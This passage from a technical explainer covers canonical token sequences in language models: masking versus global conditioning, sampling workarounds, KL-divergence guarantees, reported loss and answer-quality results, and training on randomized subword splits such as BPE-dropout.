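Vieira and colleagues call masking the local method and compare it with a global method, which conditions on the whole output being canonical. The global method gives non-canonical sequences probability zero and divides the probability of every canonical sequence by the canonicality rate Z, which is 0.75 here. The result is the only distribution over canonical sequences that preserves their original relative probabilities.

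Other rules that software enforces token by token cause the same distortion. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that must use the word "good". If the software only prevents the output from ending until the word appears, outputs tend to be too long, because nothing makes the model write the word early.

Sampling from the global distribution one token at a time requires calculating how likely each possible next token is to lead to a non-canonical sequence later. That means summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible. There are two practical workarounds.

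Rejection sampling generates text from the original model without constraints, discards any non-canonical output, and tries again. It samples exactly from the model's distribution over canonical outputs, but needs 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that an output is canonical. GPT-2 small's canonicality rate of 27% means 3.7 attempts, and longer outputs need more. The software can abandon an attempt at its first non-canonical token, but a service that streams its text would already have shown the user the beginning of that attempt.

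Alternatively, the software can use importance weights to correct the outputs of the local method. As in the estimate of Z, an output's weight is the product of its permitted totals, here 0.5 for [c, b] and 1 for [b, c]. The software generates several masked outputs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Masking draws the two outputs equally often, so weighting them restores the ratio of one to two. With few outputs the result is only approximate, and the service must generate all of them to deliver one.

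The distortion is usually far smaller than in this example. If the total probability of the permitted tokens is close to 1 at every step, all the weights are close to 1 and the two methods nearly agree.

### A guarantee about token sequences

Conditioning always brings a model closer to its training data, as long as these data contain only canonical sequences. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the distribution of the training data and p is the model, then

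D(q, p) = Σ q(s) × log2 [q(s) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over all sequences s that q can produce. The divergence is zero only if p matches q exactly. The global method replaces p(s) with p(s)/Z for every canonical s, so the new divergence is

Σ q(s) × log2 [q(s) × Z / p(s)] = D(q, p) + log2 Z.

The log2 Z term comes out of the sum because the q(s) add up to 1. Z is below 1, so log2 Z is negative and the divergence falls by exactly −log2 Z, regardless of how good the model was otherwise.

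The local method also reduces the divergence. Vieira and colleagues prove that the reduction equals the average of −log2 w(s) over the training data, where w(s) is the weight of sequence s. No weight exceeds 1, so the reduction cannot be negative, but its size depends on the text.

### Why the guarantee does not cover texts

Users read text, and neither method is guaranteed to bring a model's text closer to the training data. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the original model can produce the same text through several token sequences. Its divergence over token sequences counts all non-canonical probability as error, even when those sequences decode to good text.

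The effect on a single text is easy to calculate for the global method. It keeps only the canonical sequence and divides its probability by Z, so

new probability of x = p(x) × (canonical share of x) / Z.

Conditioning makes a text more probable if its canonical share is above Z and less probable if it is below. The passage about Robert Boulter had a canonical share of 2.7% under GPT-2. If Z were 27%, conditioning would make the passage a tenth as probable.

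Ruling out non-canonical token sequences is not guaranteed to improve a model's text probabilities. If a model already gave every text the right probability but sometimes used non-canonical sequences, ruling them out could only leave those probabilities unchanged or make them worse.

### Effect on the loss

Vieira and colleagues tested both methods on six models, using newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles from WikiText. The table gives the average loss in bits per string, where lower is better.

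| Model | Newspaper: original | Local | Global | Wikipedia: original | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 194.5 | 193.1 | 334.1 | 333.2 | 332.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 188.9 | 188.2 | 320.8 | 319.1 | 319.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 171.2 | 171.1 | 169.7 | 286.7 | 284.4 | 285.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 165.0 | 165.0 | 164.2 | 264.6 | 262.0 | 263.7 |
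| Llama-3.1-8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The improvements are at most about 1%. The global method did better on all the newspaper text, but the local method did better on Wikipedia for every model except GPT-2 medium. The Wikipedia strings are more than twice as long and have odd spacing, so the models likely put more probability on non-canonical tokens. This would favor the local method, because it gains from every such token, while the global method gains the same amount on every string.

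The original losses count only the canonical sequence of each text, which makes the original models look worse at predicting text than they are. We can roughly correct for this using the gaps that Chirkova and colleagues measured for GPT-2. The Wikipedia strings average 295 characters, so at 0.005 bits per character, adding the non-canonical sequences would lower the original loss by about 1.5 bits, which is most of the 1.9 bits that GPT-2 small gained from conditioning. The newspaper strings average 117 characters, and GPT-2's gap on news was smaller, at 0.0028 bits per character. This correction is only about 0.3 bits, so most of the gain would remain.

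### Training with the mask

A model uses some of its capacity to learn which splits are canonical. If the mask already enforces this, training could use that capacity for something else. Vieira and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning two GPT-2 models, both with and without the mask built into the output layer. Training minimized the loss on the new text plus a penalty, given a small weight, for diverging from the original model. The table shows the loss on the text, in bits per string, for the smallest penalty weight.

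| Model and text | Before | Fine-tuned without mask | Fine-tuned with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, newspaper | 201.4 | 143.7 | 143.6 |
| Medium, newspaper | 195.0 | 128.6 | 128.3 |
| Small, Wikipedia | 369.2 | 331.7 | 331.7 |
| Medium, Wikipedia | 334.1 | 293.9 | 293.7 |

Before fine-tuning, masking lowered GPT-2 small's loss on Wikipedia by 2.2 bits. Fine-tuning alone lowered the loss a great deal, and adding the mask lowered it by at most another 0.3 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model the canonical splits of that text, including its odd spacing. Training a large model from scratch with the mask might help more, but nobody has reported testing this.

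### Effect on answers and speed

Chatzi and colleagues compared answer quality under ordinary sampling and canonical generation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used only outputs that became non-canonical under ordinary sampling, since the others are identical under both methods. For each of these outputs, they generated ten new continuations with each method, starting from the token where it became non-canonical, and scored the results. The table shows the scores for German, first with ordinary sampling and then with canonical generation.

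| Task | Score | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Rating by a trained network | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Spell checking | Closeness to the text without typos | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | Similarity in meaning | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Math problems | Accuracy | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

Across all languages and tasks, canonical generation scored lower in 28 of 44 comparisons, the same in 14 and higher in 2. Llama's score for Portuguese spell checking fell the most, from 0.81 to 0.72. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error, however, and the paper describes the two methods as comparable.

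The likely reason is that masking can leave a model without a good continuation. Suppose a model's tokenizer encodes " world" as a single token, but the model has already written " wor". The mask blocks every way of completing "world", so the model has to write another word or a misspelling. Scores fell most consistently on spell checking, in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because misspelt prompts lead models to start words with unusual pieces.

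The loss is much smaller when averaged over all outputs. In Qwen's German translations, 17.6% were non-canonical, so a fall of 0.02 in the quality of those translations lowers the overall average by about 0.004. Llama's rate for English rephrasing was 0.2%, so the effect on that average is negligible.

Canonical generation also had little effect on speed. The models took around 20 milliseconds per token, and the change ranged from a 2-millisecond decrease to a 4-millisecond increase.

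### Text that a mask can wrongly forbid

A mask that runs a full round-trip test at every step can block ordinary text, as the newline exception in GPT-2 shows. The test rejects the second of two single newlines, even though the sequence would become canonical if an "I" came next. If the model writes the double-newline token instead, the test rejects the "I". The model could therefore never start a new paragraph after a blank line.

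The fast pair test also rejects the two single newlines, but it accepts the double newline followed by "I", which is the non-canonical version.

Vieira and colleagues exempted such pairs from the test, but this only partly solves the problem. A complete solution would check whether any canonical sequence starts with the tokens so far, which requires an exact model of the pre-tokenizer. Until such a model exists, a mask that permits too much is safer than one that permits too little, because a round-trip test on the finished output can still find the non-canonical sequences the mask allowed.

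Prompts that end mid-word cause a similar problem. If a user asks a base model to continue "Hello wor" and the mask tests the prompt and output together, the model cannot write "ld". Testing only the output would avoid this.

Vieira and colleagues also warn that canonical generation may disproportionately affect rare or unconventional spellings, because models often divide their probability among several splits. Under the global method, a word would keep roughly its canonical share of its original probability if Z were close to 1. "Tongueless", with a canonical share of 0.474 under Gemma, would lose about half its probability, and "hypnopaturist", with a share of 0.0004, would become about 2,500 times less likely. Rare names and words in small languages could also lose probability this way, although none of the experiments measured how often such words disappeared.

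They also raise the concern that the constraint could make models less robust to noisy or adversarial inputs. Masking the output doesn't change the model's weights, so it should not affect how the model reads a prompt. Training with the mask could affect this, but their experiments did not test it.

### Training on varied splits

Some developers want models to cope with unusual splits rather than avoid them. *Subword Regularization* (2018) introduced a way to do this for machine translation by drawing a random split each time a sentence comes up in training. This made translation more accurate and robust, especially when training data were scarce or the test text came from a different field.

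*BPE-Dropout* (2019) brought the idea to byte-pair encoding. At each step of encoding, the program ignores each available merge with a fixed probability, usually 10%, and applies the highest-ranking merge that remains. It stops when none remains. With the toy rules, "cab" would come out as follows:

| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |
| [ca, b] | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
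| [c, ab] | 0.1 × 0.9 | 9% |
| [c, a, b] | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |

After training, the program encodes prompts in the usual way, without ignoring any merges. But a model that had learned these data perfectly would write "cab" non-canonically 19% of the time. If each word had an 81% chance of being canonical, independently of the others, a 100-word text would be canonical less than once in a billion times. The guarantee for conditioning would also fail, because it requires canonical training data.

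This training can also make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), a model trained with BPE-dropout did 1.40% worse than one trained only for its normal vocabulary. But it did better when the vocabulary was capped at 2,048 tokens, a setting neither model had been trained for, with a loss of 1.93 bits per byte compared with 2.37. A third model, trained on several vocabulary sizes, reached 1.46 with the same cap but did 3.44% worse at the normal size.

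Languages with little training data may gain more. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) explains that multilingual tokenizers often cut words in these languages into too many pieces, and random splits sometimes match a word's meaningful parts better. It cites a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues that used varied splits to raise scores on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, by up to 2.5 points.

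Training on random splits can make a model much more robust. Steger and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama models on questions using splits found by an adversarial search for ones that cause wrong answers. The accuracy of the model trained on canonical splits fell from 94% to 6.1%, while one trained on random splits still scored 69.6%.

Even without further training, including randomly split examples in the prompt helped somewhat. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 70.3% of randomly split questions about letters in words when the prompt contained ten canonically split examples, and 81.7% when the examples were randomly split.

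Developers could combine this training with canonical generation. In the training examples that Steger and colleagues print, the random splits affect the question but leave the answer in its normal tokens. A model trained this way could learn to read unusual splits without learning to write them, and a mask could block any that it still produced. Their experiments cover only question answering and do not measure how often the models write non-canonical sequences.

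### Use in practice

Both groups that proposed canonical generation released research code, but common serving options such as banned words and lists of permitted tokens do not enforce it. The closest practical use is structured output, where software makes a model follow a format such as a fixed list of labels or a grammar for code. These constraints usually apply to the text, so the model can still choose among several ways of splitting the same string into tokens.

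Allowing non-canonical splits may not matter for familiar strings. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compared a decoder that allows every split with one that allows only canonical splits. Qwen3-8B picked labels from sets of 500 to 5,000, always taking the most probable permitted token. The two decoders produced identical tokens in all 400 samples. A developer could add a canonical mask to the first decoder without changing anything else in it.

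*Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) reports a case where the split did matter. Under a grammar constraint, a model narrowly preferred a single-space token where the tokenizer would have used a longer one. It then continued in short tokens, writing "house" as [h, ous, e], and used about 40% more tokens overall. On another system, slight differences in arithmetic changed the choice, and the same model wrote the canonical sequence from the start.

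*Grammar-as-a-Drafter* inserts the canonical tokens directly wherever the grammar allows only one string. This saves time, partly because the output has fewer tokens. But the inserted tokens differ from the ones the model would have written, which can change the values it chooses afterwards.
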